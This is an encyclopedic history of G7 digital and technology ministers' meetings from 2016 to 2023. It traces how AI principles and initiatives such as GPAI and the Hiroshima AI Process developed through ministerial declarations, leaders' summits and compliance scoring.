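# G7 digital and technology ministers' meetings and AI since 2016

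## Takamatsu 2016: the ministers' meeting is revived and Japan proposes AI principles

The G7 digital and technology ministers' meetings bring together the ministers for communications, digital policy and technology of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with the European Union. Japan revived the meetings in 2016 after a gap of about two decades, and they have taken place in most years since, under changing names. The term artificial intelligence (AI) appeared once in the 2016 declaration, in a list, but AI has since become a main subject of the ministers' texts.

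### How the G7 works

The G7, or Group of Seven, dates from the 1970s, when the leaders of the large industrial democracies began meeting to discuss the world economy. Helmut Schmidt of Germany and Valéry Giscard d'Estaing of France started it, as the German state secretary Matthias Machnig noted in *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), a transcript published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Russia was a member from 1998 to 2014, when the group was called the G8. The G7 has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. Its members' commitments are politically but not legally binding, so the *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), from the University of Toronto's Global Governance Program, classes it as an informal, "soft law" institution.

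The G7 has no secretariat, so the presidency does most of the organizing. The presidency rotates each calendar year in a fixed order (Japan in 2016, Italy in 2017, Canada in 2018), and the EU does not take a turn. The presiding country sets the agenda, hosts the leaders' summit and decides which ministers will meet, so a ministerial track can lapse simply because nobody calls a meeting. Science ministers, for example, met in 2008 but not again until 2013, and next in 2015, according to a German research ministry notice on the press service lifePR.

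Officials write most of a ministerial declaration before the ministers arrive. The presidency circulates a draft, the other delegations propose amendments, and together they soften or remove wording that any member will not accept, because the final text is issued in every member's name. CircleID's *Reflections on the G7 ICT Ministers Meeting in Japan* (2016) describes "months of preparatory work" before the two days of talks. The leaders' personal representatives, known as "sherpas", do the same job for the leaders' summit. If the members cannot agree, the presidency can still issue a chair's statement in its own name.

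Leaders may give ministers a task, or ministers may send their results to the summit in the hope that the leaders will adopt them. The one earlier meeting of this kind came about because leaders had given ministers a task.

### The forerunner: 1995 or 1996?

G7 ministers and European commissioners met in Brussels on 25 and 26 February 1995 for a conference on the "information society". According to the G7's *Chair's Conclusions* (1995), the leaders had asked for the conference at their Naples summit in July 1994. The partners resolved to work together on eight core principles, including competition, private investment, open access to networks and universal service. They also launched eleven pilot projects, in areas such as electronic libraries, telemedicine and online government, and wanted them under way by the next summit, in Halifax.

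Sources disagree on whether the last such meeting before Takamatsu was in 1995 or 1996. *G7 ICT Ministers Make Advances in Kagawa* (Dragus 2016), an analysis for the G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students run from the University of Toronto, gives 1996. But Takaichi Sanae, the Japanese minister who chaired the Takamatsu meeting, spoke of a gap of 21 years, which implies 1995, as did the American and Canadian delegates. Digital Watch's *Open forum*, a report of a later Japanese session, also gives 1995.

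The Brussels meeting took place in 1995, and the later date probably comes from a different event. The G7 Research Group's own web page, *Global Information Society*, lists the meeting next to a conference held in Midrand, South Africa, in May 1996. President Nelson Mandela convened that conference on what information technology could do for developing countries, according to CORDIS's *Information Society and Development*, a European Commission notice. Naidoo, in *Naidoo Statement at Press Launch of ISAD*, described it as a South African initiative that the G7 leaders had welcomed at Halifax. So Midrand was a follow-up to Brussels, but not a meeting of G7 ministers.

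### What the ministers adopted

The G7 ministers for information and communication technology (ICT) met in Takamatsu, Japan, on 29 and 30 April 2016. Canada and France sent civil servants instead of ministers: an assistant deputy minister and a director general, respectively. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which does much of the G7's analysis, attended as observers. Companies, academics and officials held a conference alongside the meeting.

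The meeting produced three texts. The *Charter for the Digitally Connected World* sets out the goals and principles, which Takaichi said should serve for the next 10 to 15 years. The G7's Joint Declaration (2016) is the plan for carrying out the Charter. In its annex, "Opportunities for Collaboration" (2016), individual members describe projects and invite the others to join.

Most of this is about getting people online and letting data move. The best-known aim was to bring 1.5 billion more people online by 2020. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications put the number of people then offline at 3.9 billion, or 53% of humanity, so the aim meant connecting more than a third of them in about four years. The ministers undertook only to "seek to catalyze" efforts by governments, companies and others toward it. The number came from the Global Connect Initiative, an American programme.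 Two weeks earlier, the initiative had held a high-level event with the World Bank, where participants announced investment of more than $20 billion.

The ministers used firmer language on data. They opposed "data localization" rules, which force companies to keep data or servers inside a country, unless a legitimate public policy objective justifies them. They also opposed making companies hand over the source code of mass-market software to enter a market, but accepted that governments have a legitimate interest in checking such products for security. They promised to work on privacy rules that function across borders.

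AI appears in paragraph 27 of the declaration's 34 numbered paragraphs, under the heading of research and development. There the ministers reaffirmed their commitment to encouraging research on emerging technologies and gave five examples: the Internet of Things, big data, 5G networks, AI and robotics. One more sentence follows, on taking into account the wider social and economic implications of "such technologies" while staying "technology neutral", that is, not singling out any one of them, which left little room for principles specific to AI.

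The term AI does not appear in the Charter, which has only a line about research on, and adoption of, "emerging technologies". In one entry in the annex, Japan, Germany and Italy "welcome collaboration" on studying services that use networked AI, autonomous systems and robotics. They say the study will look at "possible principles in development of networked AI" and at its social and economic effects. This is the only mention of principles for AI in the three texts. Such an annex is useful to a presidency because a country can record an interest there that the others need not share.

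### The paper on the table

Japan had wanted more. Two weeks before the meeting, The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016) reported that the Japanese government would propose common international rules with which AI developers "will have to comply". According to the article, the plan arose from worries that AI programs could run out of control and harm people or leak personal information, and from some experts' prediction that AI would surpass the human brain by 2045.

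In Takamatsu, Takaichi handed out a one-page document by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. It contains eight principles, each with a one-line definition, for "AI to be networked", meaning AI systems that will run as part of a communications network rather than on their own.

| Principle | Definition in the Japanese paper, paraphrased |
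|---|---|
| Transparency | Ensure that people can explain and verify how the AI network system behaves |
| User assistance | Take care that the system can help users and gives them suitable opportunities to choose |
| Controllability | Ensure that humans can control the system |
| Security | Ensure that the system is robust and dependable |
| Safety | Take care that the system does not endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties |
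| Privacy | Take care that the system does not infringe the privacy of users and third parties |
| Ethics | Respect human dignity and individual autonomy when researching and developing networked AI |
| Accountability | Researchers and developers answer to users and other stakeholders |

Some of these terms have narrower meanings than a reader might expect. Transparency covers explaining and checking a system's behaviour, but not publishing data or documentation. Safety means bodily safety. Developers are to "ensure" transparency, control and security, but only to give "consideration" to safety and privacy, though this difference may be partly due to translation. The principles apply only to people who research and build AI, so companies and governments that merely use it have no duties under them.

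Along with the list, Takaichi asked the G7 to begin discussing an international guideline made up of such principles, for researchers and developers to take into account in their work. Her model was the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security, which are recommendations without legal force. The newspaper had described rules that developers must comply with, so either the Japanese government lowered its aim in the last two weeks before the meeting or the newspaper overstated it.

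Takaichi presented the principles and the ministers discussed them, but the meeting did not adopt them. None of the eight definitions is in the Charter, the declaration or the annex, and the website of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists the page of definitions separately, as "distributed material". In its summary, *Outcomes of the G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa* (2016), the ministry wrote "we agreed" about the Internet of Things, data localization and the 1.5 billion users, but "Japan proposed" about principles for AI.

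It is less clear how warmly the other delegations received the idea. According to The Japan Times, Takaichi said after the first day that her call for further discussion had general support, but this is the proposer's own account. At the closing press conference, all seven visiting heads of delegation made opening statements, several of them long, and none mentioned AI. They talked about data flows, connectivity, 5G and Industry 4.0.

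The subject came up again only when a reporter from the Kyodo news agency asked the British minister, Ed Vaizey, what he thought of setting international basic rules for AI development. Vaizey called the Japanese approach "very sensible" and said the meeting had helped push AI up the British government's agenda. He said Britain would like to work with Japan "in refining these principles". His answer was friendly but noncommittal, because he had been asked about rules and spoke instead about ethical principles that still needed work.

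### What reached the leaders

At the same press conference, Takaichi promised to pass the results to the leaders, who were to meet at Ise-Shima, Japan, on 26 and 27 May. She kept the promise on the data provisions. The leaders attached a text on digital matters, *G7 Principles and Actions on Cyber*, to their declaration. In it they welcomed the Charter and repeated whole passages from the ministers' declaration on data localization, privacy and source code.

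The leaders put these in a different setting, though. Much of their text concerns security, including how international law applies in cyberspace, when a cyber operation could amount to an armed attack, and what states may do in self-defence. In *The G7 and Cyberspace*, the ICT4Peace Foundation, which works on the peaceful use of information technology, called the text the G7's most elaborate statement on cyber policy since 2011. The corresponding section of the G7's *Group of Seven Ise-Shima Leaders' Declaration* (2016) is headed "Cyber", and in it the leaders set up a new working group on security and stability in cyberspace.

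AI and the figure of 1.5 billion are both missing from that section and from the attached text. Sherpas had four weeks, and it was easy to reuse sentences that all seven governments had already cleared. No such sentence existed on AI principles, which is probably why AI was left out.

### Counting and scoring promises

Outsiders who want to know whether the G7 keeps its promises usually turn to the G7 Research Group, which has published yearly compliance reports since 1996. Its work has two steps, which readers often treat as one.

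The first is counting commitments. Under the group's manual, a commitment must be discrete, precise, politically binding, directed at the future, and collective. The group sorts statements largely by their verbs. "Commit", "pledge", "seek" and "continue to" mark a commitment, while "welcome" and "recognize the importance" do not. "Encourage" and "promote" may go either way. Dragus found 35 commitments in the Takamatsu declaration, compared with three in 1996. The G7's agriculture ministers made 43 in 2016, and its foreign ministers made 40.

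Under the 2026 edition of the manual, the ministers' reaffirmed commitment to encourage AI research would count as a commitment, though one of low ambition, because they promised no more than they were already doing. The annex entry by Japan, Germany and Italy would not count, because its verb is "welcome". Takaichi's eight principles would also be excluded, because the ministers never adopted them.

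Scoring comes second, and here the group works from a selection of the *leaders'* commitments. The G7 Research Group's *Compliance Coding Manual* (2016) already described the reports as covering chosen "priority commitments"; for the 2025 summit the group took 20 out of 150. Each member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for work in progress and −1 for failure, usually over the year until the next summit. The group averages these scores and often converts the average *s* into a percentage:

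(*s* + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

In the manual's example, seven members score +1, Russia scores 0 and Italy scores −1. The sum is 6, the average over nine members is 0.67, and the percentage is 83.5. Converting the average to a percentage makes the results look better than they are, because the score would be 50% even if every member had started on a promise and none had finished.

Dragus closed by reporting that leaders had complied with their priority ICT commitments from 1996 to 2014 at a rate of 84.5%. This rate covers earlier commitments made by leaders, so it is not a forecast for the ministers at Takamatsu. The sample is also small. According to *G7 France*, a volume on the 2026 summit, the group had by then assessed 22 digital commitments in all, with yearly results between 72% and 100%.

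A high score is decent evidence that governments acted in the direction they had promised, but weak evidence that they acted because of the promise. The group does not require strict causality, so a government that fulfils a pledge by chance can still count as complying. Even without a G7, almost any rich country in 2016 would have kept a promise to go on encouraging AI research. The score also measures only what governments do, not whether it worked.

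The ministers at Takamatsu agreed to very little follow-up of their own beyond returning to the declaration at later meetings "at the Presidency's discretion". Italy, which held the next presidency, had said it intended to convene the ICT ministers in 2017, and Takaichi promised to bring concrete achievements to that meeting. Her ministry, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, kept working on AI and in 2016 set up an expert group, the Conference toward AI Network Society, to study the social, economic, ethical and legal issues (Tsuchiya, 2018). The ministry also lists an international forum on the same theme among the follow-ups to Takamatsu.

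## Turin to the Global Partnership on AI, 2017 to 2020

### Turin, September 2017

Italy hosted the ministers in Turin on 25 and 26 September 2017 and also invited the industry ministers. This time the ministers were acting on a request from the G7 leaders, who had met in May at Taormina, in Sicily, and adopted an action plan on innovation, skills and labour. The leaders had asked the ICT and industry ministers to work out the part on production under the headings of inclusiveness, openness and security, with infrastructure as a priority. The ministers recalled this request at the start of the G7's *ICT and Industry Ministers' Declaration* (2017). Taormina was also the first summit at which G7 leaders discussed AI, according to Byrd (2020), in *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report*.

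AI now had a heading of its own, but only one paragraph under it. Technical standards got four paragraphs and intellectual property five. In the AI paragraph the ministers wrote that they "share the vision of human-centric A.I." and that it drives innovation and growth. They left the rest to an annex, the G7's *Multistakeholder Exchange on Human Centric AI for Our Societies* (2017). ("Multistakeholder", a favourite word of the track, means that companies, academics and civil society take part alongside governments.)

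The annex comes closest to defining "human-centric" where the ministers speak of advancing AI "in harmony with our laws, our policies and our values". This test is loose because each member applies its own laws and policies, so a government could call almost any lawful use of AI human-centric. The phrase probably lasted partly because no member had to change anything to accept it.

The ministers then acknowledged the importance of four things:

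1. thorough research into the economic, ethical, cultural, regulatory and legal issues, so that policymakers, industry and civil society understand them;
2. "noting" the discussions already under way on growth, jobs, productivity, innovation, accountability, transparency, privacy, cybersecurity and safety;
3. exploring ways to involve all these groups in policy and regulatory questions about AI;
4. a better understanding of how the whole of society can share in the benefits, and of how workers will get the skills they need.

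None of this is a rule or a principle. Five of the eight principles that Japan had proposed at Takamatsu appear in the second point, but only as topics under discussion. Two others, controllability and user assistance, do not appear at all. The ministers credited Takamatsu with starting the debate and cited the Japanese expert group's draft guidelines for AI research as an example of the exchanges that followed. They promised more dialogue, with the OECD's support.

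The Italian host, Carlo Calenda, said policymakers needed a conference with outside experts because "we know that we don't know". He also warned that digitalization would create winners and losers and could provoke a backlash like the one against globalization. Ermert (2017), who reported both remarks in *G7 ICT Ministers* for the news service Intellectual Property Watch, was less impressed with the declaration, finding "highly familiar commitments" in much of it, such as better protection of intellectual property.

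The criticism is fair, because the ministers mostly repeated earlier commitments. They wrote that they "reiterate" 14 principles, including the opposition to data localization and forced disclosure of source code that they had agreed at Takamatsu, and they reaffirmed the goal of 1.5 billion new internet users. AI was one of the few subjects on which they said something new, and there they said they needed to learn more.

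### Montreal, March 2018

Canada, which held the next presidency, assigned the subject to innovation ministers, who met jointly with employment ministers in Montreal on 27 and 28 March 2018. The theme was "preparing for jobs of the future". The second of three annexes to the G7's *Chairs' Summary* (2018) is a statement on AI that the innovation ministers issued in their own names.

It is a much fuller text than the Turin annex. The ministers set themselves three linked aims: economic growth from AI, more trust in AI so that people and companies adopt it, and the inclusion of groups that technology companies tend to overlook. Then they listed what members "will endeavor to" do:

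- invest in basic and early applied research, and help start-ups and workers, partly by removing "unjustifiable" regulatory barriers to applied AI;
- encourage research on ethics, on bias in datasets and on automated decision-making;
- make the public more aware of AI's benefits and wider implications;
- promote human-centric AI and its commercial adoption through privacy enforcement, cybersecurity and industry research on safety;
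- open up government data for AI and support voluntary technical standards;
- spread the statement around the world.

Governments would pay for research, share data and enforce the privacy laws they already had. The ministers left the job of making AI systems safe largely to companies. They used "industry-led" or "led by industry" four times in the statement, including to describe the processes for promoting "safety and vigilance" in design and the guidance on when a human should intervene in an AI system's decisions.

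They also agreed that Canada would host a conference on AI that autumn, with the help of a temporary working group. The Government of Canada's news release *G7 Employment and Innovation Ministers prepare for jobs of the future* (2018) lists the conference among the meeting's six results.

### From the ministers' text to the leaders'

About ten weeks later, on 9 June 2018, the leaders adopted the G7's *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) at their summit in Quebec. They had not addressed AI at Ise-Shima in 2016, but this separate document made 12 commitments on it. Its introduction cited both the Montreal statement and the Turin declaration. Sherpas worked from an existing text on AI.

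| Subject | Ministers, Montreal | Leaders, Charlevoix |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the promise | Members "will endeavor to" act | Leaders "commit to" act, though the first commitment is to "endeavour" |
| Privacy | Safeguard privacy and enforce existing privacy law | Nearly the same passage, plus "the development of appropriate legal regimes" |
| Human intervention in AI decisions | Encourage guidance, "notably" from industry | Foster initiatives that provide guidance, with no mention of industry |
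| Source code | Oppose forced disclosure for mass-market software, but accept that governments may need to check its security | Treat disclosure as a discriminatory trade practice, with no exception for security checks |
| Inclusion | Consult a long list of groups, including LGBTQ, disabled and indigenous people | Involve women and "marginalized individuals" as creators and decision-makers |
| Dialogue | Hold talks with OECD support and a conference in Canada | Hold talks, with no mention of the OECD or the conference |

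The copying is clearest in the privacy passage, which takes up about 80 words of the Montreal statement. The leaders kept its clauses in the same order, from cybersecurity to industry research on "safety, assurance, data quality, and data security". Their main addition was a clause on legal regimes that allowed for new laws, whereas the ministers had promised only to enforce existing privacy law. But the leaders also changed "enforcement" to "appropriate enforcement", which gives a reluctant government more discretion.

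Other changes reflect what particular governments wanted that summer. Half of the 12 commitments refer to women or gender, a priority of the Canadian presidency. The commitment on source code also names "forced technology transfer", meaning rules that make foreign companies share technology in return for market access. The ministers had not used the term. According to Intellectual Property Watch (2018), the United States favoured the term, which was aimed at China, and the leaders included it in their communiqué to ease tensions with Washington.

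The leaders did not take up some of the ministers' more specific ideas, such as open government data, research on biased datasets and the removal of regulatory barriers. They did add a line encouraging "voluntary codes of conduct" for the security of AI and other new technologies. The leaders' text carried more authority than the ministers' but was somewhat less detailed and just as hard to enforce.

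Few people noticed the contents of the summit's communiqué at the time. President Donald Trump withdrew his support for it by tweet, which Intellectual Property Watch said nearly turned the contents into a footnote. *G7 leaders commit to STI concerns* (Silva, 2018) reported that science and technology groups in Canada wanted "action beyond signatures on a piece of paper".

No measure of that action is available. The G7 Research Group counted 315 commitments at Charlevoix and scored 20 of them, but none of those listed in *2018 G7 Charlevoix Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Hou, Tops and Ou, 2019) comes from the AI vision. The closest is a promise to give workers skills for emerging technologies, on which every member got full marks in *2018 Charlevoix G7 Final Compliance Report* (Hou, Tops and Ou, 2019). The group's Paris office later scored five more commitments in *The G7 from Charlevoix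 to Biarritz* (Emorine, 2020), none of them on AI.

Canada held the conference in Montreal on 6 December 2018. About 150 people attended, chosen by the G7 members from companies, government, universities and civil society. The Government of Canada's *G7 Multistakeholder Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes a single day of expert presentations and group sessions on "Enabling the Responsible Adoption of AI". The conference's most lasting result was an announcement by two G7 governments.

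### A panel for AI

On 7 June 2018, two days before the leaders adopted the Common Vision at Charlevoix, Canada and France called for an "international study group" on AI in their *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2018). Government experts, scientists, companies and civil society would work in the group independently, with a small permanent staff, to analyse the technology and its consequences. The leaders did not mention the idea in the Common Vision.

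At the December conference, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and the French digital minister, Mounir Mahjoubi, named the project the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (McIntyre, 2018, *Canada and France plan an international panel for ethical AI*). Its model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, according to *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020) in WIRED.

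France took over the G7 presidency in 2019 and raised the panel with the digital ministers, who met in Paris on 15 May. It also invited Australia, Chile, India and New Zealand. The ministers did not adopt a declaration, so France, as host, issued a *Chair's Summary*. The summary lists Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, India and the EU as having expressed interest in the panel. Apart from the panel's two sponsors, the United States is the only G7 member not listed. France said it would continue the discussion among the sherpas until the leaders met at Biarritz in August.

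The sponsors went ahead anyway and published a declaration on the panel that month. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) describes the panel as a future "global reference point on AI". In a communiqué, the French government set out a steering committee, working groups on subjects such as governance and the future of work, a secretariat and a yearly meeting of experts. It also said the official launch would take place at Biarritz.

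That launch did not happen as planned. On 26 August the leaders, joined by those of Australia, Chile, India and South Africa, issued the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019). Two of its eight paragraphs concern AI. In the second, the leaders "acknowledge" the project, by then renamed the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), as an initiative "proposed by Canada and France", along with "other related initiatives", but stop short of supporting or joining it.

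In June 2018 Canada and France called for AI "grounded in human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth". The G7 leaders repeated those words at Biarritz, so two governments can also get wording into a summit text without first putting it in a ministerial declaration.

### Washington stays out, then joins

By January 2020, as Simonite reported, six of the seven countries supported the partnership, but it had still not launched. The Trump administration thought too much attention to regulation would hold back American companies. It also worried that the partnership might conflict with the OECD's work on AI.

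Cédric O, who had succeeded Mahjoubi, told WIRED that there was "a common consensus but for one country". He cited China in arguing to the Americans that western countries needed common rules if they did not want AI used to control their populations. This overstated GPAI's role, because the partnership could only give advice and would have had no power over governments or companies, with or without the United States.

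The United States then took over the G7 presidency. On 28 May 2020 the White House's chief technology officer, Michael Kratsios, and the president's science adviser, Kelvin Droegemeier, led a virtual meeting of science and technology ministers, and the administration announced that it would join the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). Kratsios gave China as the reason, accusing it of "twisting technology" in ways that threaten civil liberties. He told the Associated Press, in *US Joins International AI Panel*, that the democracies needed shared principles, but he did not ask for common rules. Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020) quoted him as saying that he and his colleagues had insisted that GPAI "would not be a standard-setting or policymaking body". In an account carried by the South China Morning Post, he conceded that the administration was generally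 sceptical of multilateral agreements.

O and Kratsios both invoked China, but O wanted rules while Kratsios wanted an assurance that there would be none, and Kratsios got more of what he wanted. GPAI had always been meant for study and advice, but the American terms made it harder for the body to take on any other role.

The ministers' declaration of 28 May (G7, 2020) is mostly about COVID-19. It lists five joint intentions, such as sharing research data and giving scientists time on supercomputers. The fourth is to launch GPAI, "envisioned under the 2018 and 2019 G7 Presidencies of Canada and France", and to include the pandemic in its first work. The ministers also committed to the "responsible and human-centric" development and use of AI, so Turin's phrase remained in use under an American administration wary of regulation. The founding members launched GPAI in June. Global Government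 Forum called the May meeting the formal launch, but the ministers had only stated an intention.

In July 2024 GPAI and the OECD combined their work on AI in a single partnership, which kept the GPAI name and is based at the OECD. The merger ended GPAI's status as a separate body and removed the overlap that had worried the US government.

The G7 Research Group scored the leaders' promise at Biarritz to "continue to explore ways" to share AI research results and best practices and to bring international AI initiatives together. Byrd's report divides this promise into four parts: understanding the issues better, sharing results, sharing best practices and supporting international best practices. A member needed some action on three of the four for full marks. All seven countries and the EU got full marks, for a score of +1.00, or 100%.

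Canada had substantial evidence for its mark, including GPAI itself and a centre of expertise in Montreal, to which the federal government had promised C$10 million over five years and Quebec C$5 million. The United States got the same mark, although it had stayed out of GPAI for nine of the fourteen months the report covers. *G7 France* puts overall compliance with the 2019 digital commitments at 72%, the lowest for any year, so the perfect score on AI probably has more to do with how little the leaders had promised than with what they did.

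### Did Takamatsu lead to the OECD and G20 principles?

While GPAI was stalled, the OECD produced the text that governments would cite most. In May 2019, 42 countries adopted its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, which contains the OECD AI Principles. The G20, a wider group of large economies that includes China and Russia, followed within weeks. Its trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June and endorsed the G20 AI Principles, which they drew from the OECD's. Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles* (2019) notes that they are not binding and gives five headings, which cover:

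- growth that is sustainable, reaches everyone and improves well-being
- fairness and respect for human values
- transparency, including the ability to explain what a system does
- systems that are safe, secure and robust
- accountability

Japanese officials have presented both sets of principles as the outcome of what Japan began at Takamatsu. Several documents support part of this account. In the Turin annex, the G7 ministers credited Takamatsu with starting their debate on AI, and they repeated the credit almost word for word at Montreal. The German government's site de.digital (2018) described Canada as building on Italian and Japanese work. Three years after Takaichi asked for an international guideline that followed the OECD's model, the OECD itself adopted something very similar.

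The link between the G7's debate and the OECD's text is harder to show. France's summary of the Paris meeting listed the work of the Japanese, Italian and Canadian presidencies alongside the OECD Recommendation, as separate efforts that the ministers welcomed. The leaders left Japan out. At Charlevoix they cited only Montreal and Turin, and at Biarritz they recognized the work of "the Italian and Canadian presidencies" and then welcomed the OECD's willingness to help.

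In its own account, the OECD gives more weight to its internal work. It had been studying AI since 2016, and in May 2018 its committee on digital economy policy decided to set up an expert group to prepare principles. More than 50 people from governments, business, trade unions, universities and civil society worked on them between September 2018 and February 2019.

Transparency, security, safety and accountability are on both the Japanese list and the OECD's, but almost anyone drafting AI principles in those years would have included them, so the overlap does not settle the matter either. Controllability, a more distinctive Japanese item, has no heading of its own in the OECD's list, which begins with a heading on growth and well-being that has no counterpart in Japan's.

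The Takamatsu meeting was therefore probably one of several causes of the OECD principles. Japan's role in the G20 version is easier to establish, because Japan held the G20 presidency in 2019 and hosted the ministers who endorsed the text.

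## From data and standards to generative AI, 2021 to 2023

By the end of 2020, the G7 countries were doing most of their joint work on AI through the OECD and GPAI. The digital ministers spent their next two meetings on other subjects, and AI almost disappeared from their declarations until the release of ChatGPT brought it back.

### The British and German meetings

The British presidency convened the ministers on 28 April 2021 under the theme of "building back better" after the pandemic. The G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2021) set out six areas of work: secure supply chains for telecoms equipment, technical standards, data flows, internet safety, competition in digital markets, and electronic trade documents.

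AI appears in an annex to G7 (2021), not in the main text. The annex covers technical standards, the shared specifications that let products from different makers work together, and lists the OECD AI Principles among the existing norms that standards should take into account. The ministers wanted industry to keep leading the development of standards and opposed government attempts to reshape the system.

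The ministers recommended that the leaders consider all six topics at the Cornwall summit in June. Hazra and Bisagni (2024) note in *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* that the leaders endorsed the ministers' internet safety principles at the summit. In a later statement under the British presidency, the G7 (2021) said its members had set up a group of contact points on standards and identified standards of shared interest.

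Germany hosted the next meeting in Düsseldorf on 10 and 11 May 2022, less than three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On the first day the ministers issued a separate declaration on protecting digital infrastructure from cyberattack. The G7's main *Ministerial Declaration* (2022) gave the environment its own heading, covering both the use of digital technology to cut emissions and the growing energy demand of data centres. It then covered standards, data, competition, online safety and electronic trade documents.

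The ministers mentioned AI only once, in the last paragraph, where they listed what Japan intended to focus on in 2023. One item was "a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence", which repeated wording from Turin. OpenAI released ChatGPT about six months later.

### Data Free Flow with Trust

Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT) was the main subject of the ministers' meetings in these years. The idea is that data should cross borders freely as long as governments and companies protect privacy, security and intellectual property. Japan proposed it, and the G20 leaders took it up at their Osaka summit in 2019.

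Every G7 government could support that, partly because each could stress the half it preferred. A company with customers in Germany and servers in the United States wants to move data between the two countries, while a privacy regulator wants to know what happens to the data once it arrives, including whether security agencies can read it. Ulrich Kelber, the German data protection commissioner, welcomed the 2022 declaration in a press release from his office (BfDI, 2022), but said that a global data space was possible only under principles of democracy and the rule of law.

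The ministers looked for overlap among the members' existing privacy laws rather than trying to write one law for all of them. The four parts of their 2021 roadmap were cooperation between regulators, evidence on the effects of data localization, government access to personal data that companies hold, and data sharing in priority sectors. In 2022 they added an action plan with more practical suggestions, such as studying standard contractual clauses. These are ready-made contract terms that commit a company receiving data from abroad to protect it.

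The work on government access produced the clearest result. In 2021 the ministers promised to champion the OECD's work on it, and in 2023 they welcomed the finished OECD declaration on the safeguards that apply when police and security agencies obtain such data. In 2023 they also endorsed a new body, the Institutional Arrangement for Partnership, to bring governments and outside experts together on DFFT. One goal of the DFFT work was a database of each country's data rules for businesses to consult, according to *G-7 digital ministers pledge to promote safe, ‘responsible AI’*, a report by Japan's Yomiuri newspaper carried in The Spokesman-Review. That goal is modest for a four-year-old idea, but the database would probably help companies that have to follow all those rules.

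The ministers called this approach "interoperability". Rules are interoperable when a company can use much of the same work to comply with several countries' laws, even though those laws differ. In 2023 they applied the approach to AI.

### Takasaki, April 2023

The ministers met in Takasaki, north-west of Tokyo, on 29 and 30 April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. AI was formally one of six themes, but ChatGPT dominated the talks and every minister spoke about AI, according to Asia News Network (2023). One participant called the discussions "very intense".

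The Yomiuri report says the ministers agreed on five principles for new technologies: the rule of law, due process, democracy, respect for human rights, and making use of the opportunities of innovation. All five come from one sentence in the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) about the need for "agile, more distributed and multi-stakeholder governance", where "agile" means that governments can adapt rules quickly as technology changes. The ministers did not number the principles, and strictly the sentence has four, which governments should put into practice "while harnessing the opportunities of innovation".

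Takaichi's eight principles at Takamatsu were for AI developers. The five principles at Takasaki concerned how governments make rules for all emerging technologies. Any G7 government could say it already followed these five, so they probably did more to distinguish the members from authoritarian states than to change what the members did.

The ministers said that AI policies should be "risk-based", with stricter rules for systems that could do more harm. They also settled an old question of credit in Japan's favour by writing that the discussion they began in 2016 "helped pave the way" for the OECD AI Principles. Every member accepted the sentence, but its wording was cautious and Japan held the presidency at the time.

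The ministers accepted that their policies on AI "may vary", and they adopted an action plan to make the different approaches work together. It deals with "tools for trustworthy AI", a term that covers regulations, voluntary frameworks, technical standards and methods of checking AI systems. If these tools were interoperable, a developer that had assessed a system's risks under Canada's framework could reuse much of the assessment in Japan. In the G7's action plan (2023), the ministers undertook to:

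- make companies and others more aware of international AI standards, help them take part in writing the standards, and encourage adoption;
- promote dialogue through a workshop or roundtable on risk assessment, auditing and possible certification schemes;
- work with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, on ways to measure trustworthiness;
- encourage developing and emerging economies to adopt the OECD AI Principles.

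The workshop is the only item an outsider could easily check. The ministers set no dates and said only that they would "endeavor" to promote dialogue through it.

The declaration had one paragraph on generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content. The ministers recognized a need to "take stock in the near term" of its opportunities and challenges. They planned further G7 discussions, which "could include" governance, copyright and other intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma* (2023), a summary by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, said these discussions would take place "as soon as possible", which is more than the ministers had promised in the declaration. The ministers closed by encouraging the G7 leaders to "take note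 of our discussions".

### The Hiroshima AI Process

The leaders met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May and went further than the ministers' plan for more talks. In their communiqué they repeated the ministers' list of topics almost unchanged, but called for the stocktaking to be done "immediately". They also told the relevant ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process before the year was out. In it, a G7 working group would discuss generative AI with help from the OECD and GPAI.

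The leaders also welcomed the action plan from Takasaki. The ministers had wanted AI standards to come from "private sector-led" processes, but the leaders dropped those words and said that work on standards should respect legally binding frameworks. This suited the EU, which was negotiating a binding AI Act.

For the stocktaking, the OECD sent the G7 members a questionnaire. It published the results on 7 September in *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), which it called a "snapshot in time" of the first half of the year. The members' concerns included disinformation, transparency, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety. The opportunities they saw included higher productivity, better healthcare and help with the climate crisis. Because the respondents were governments, the survey reliably shows what officials worried about but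 not how likely each harm was.

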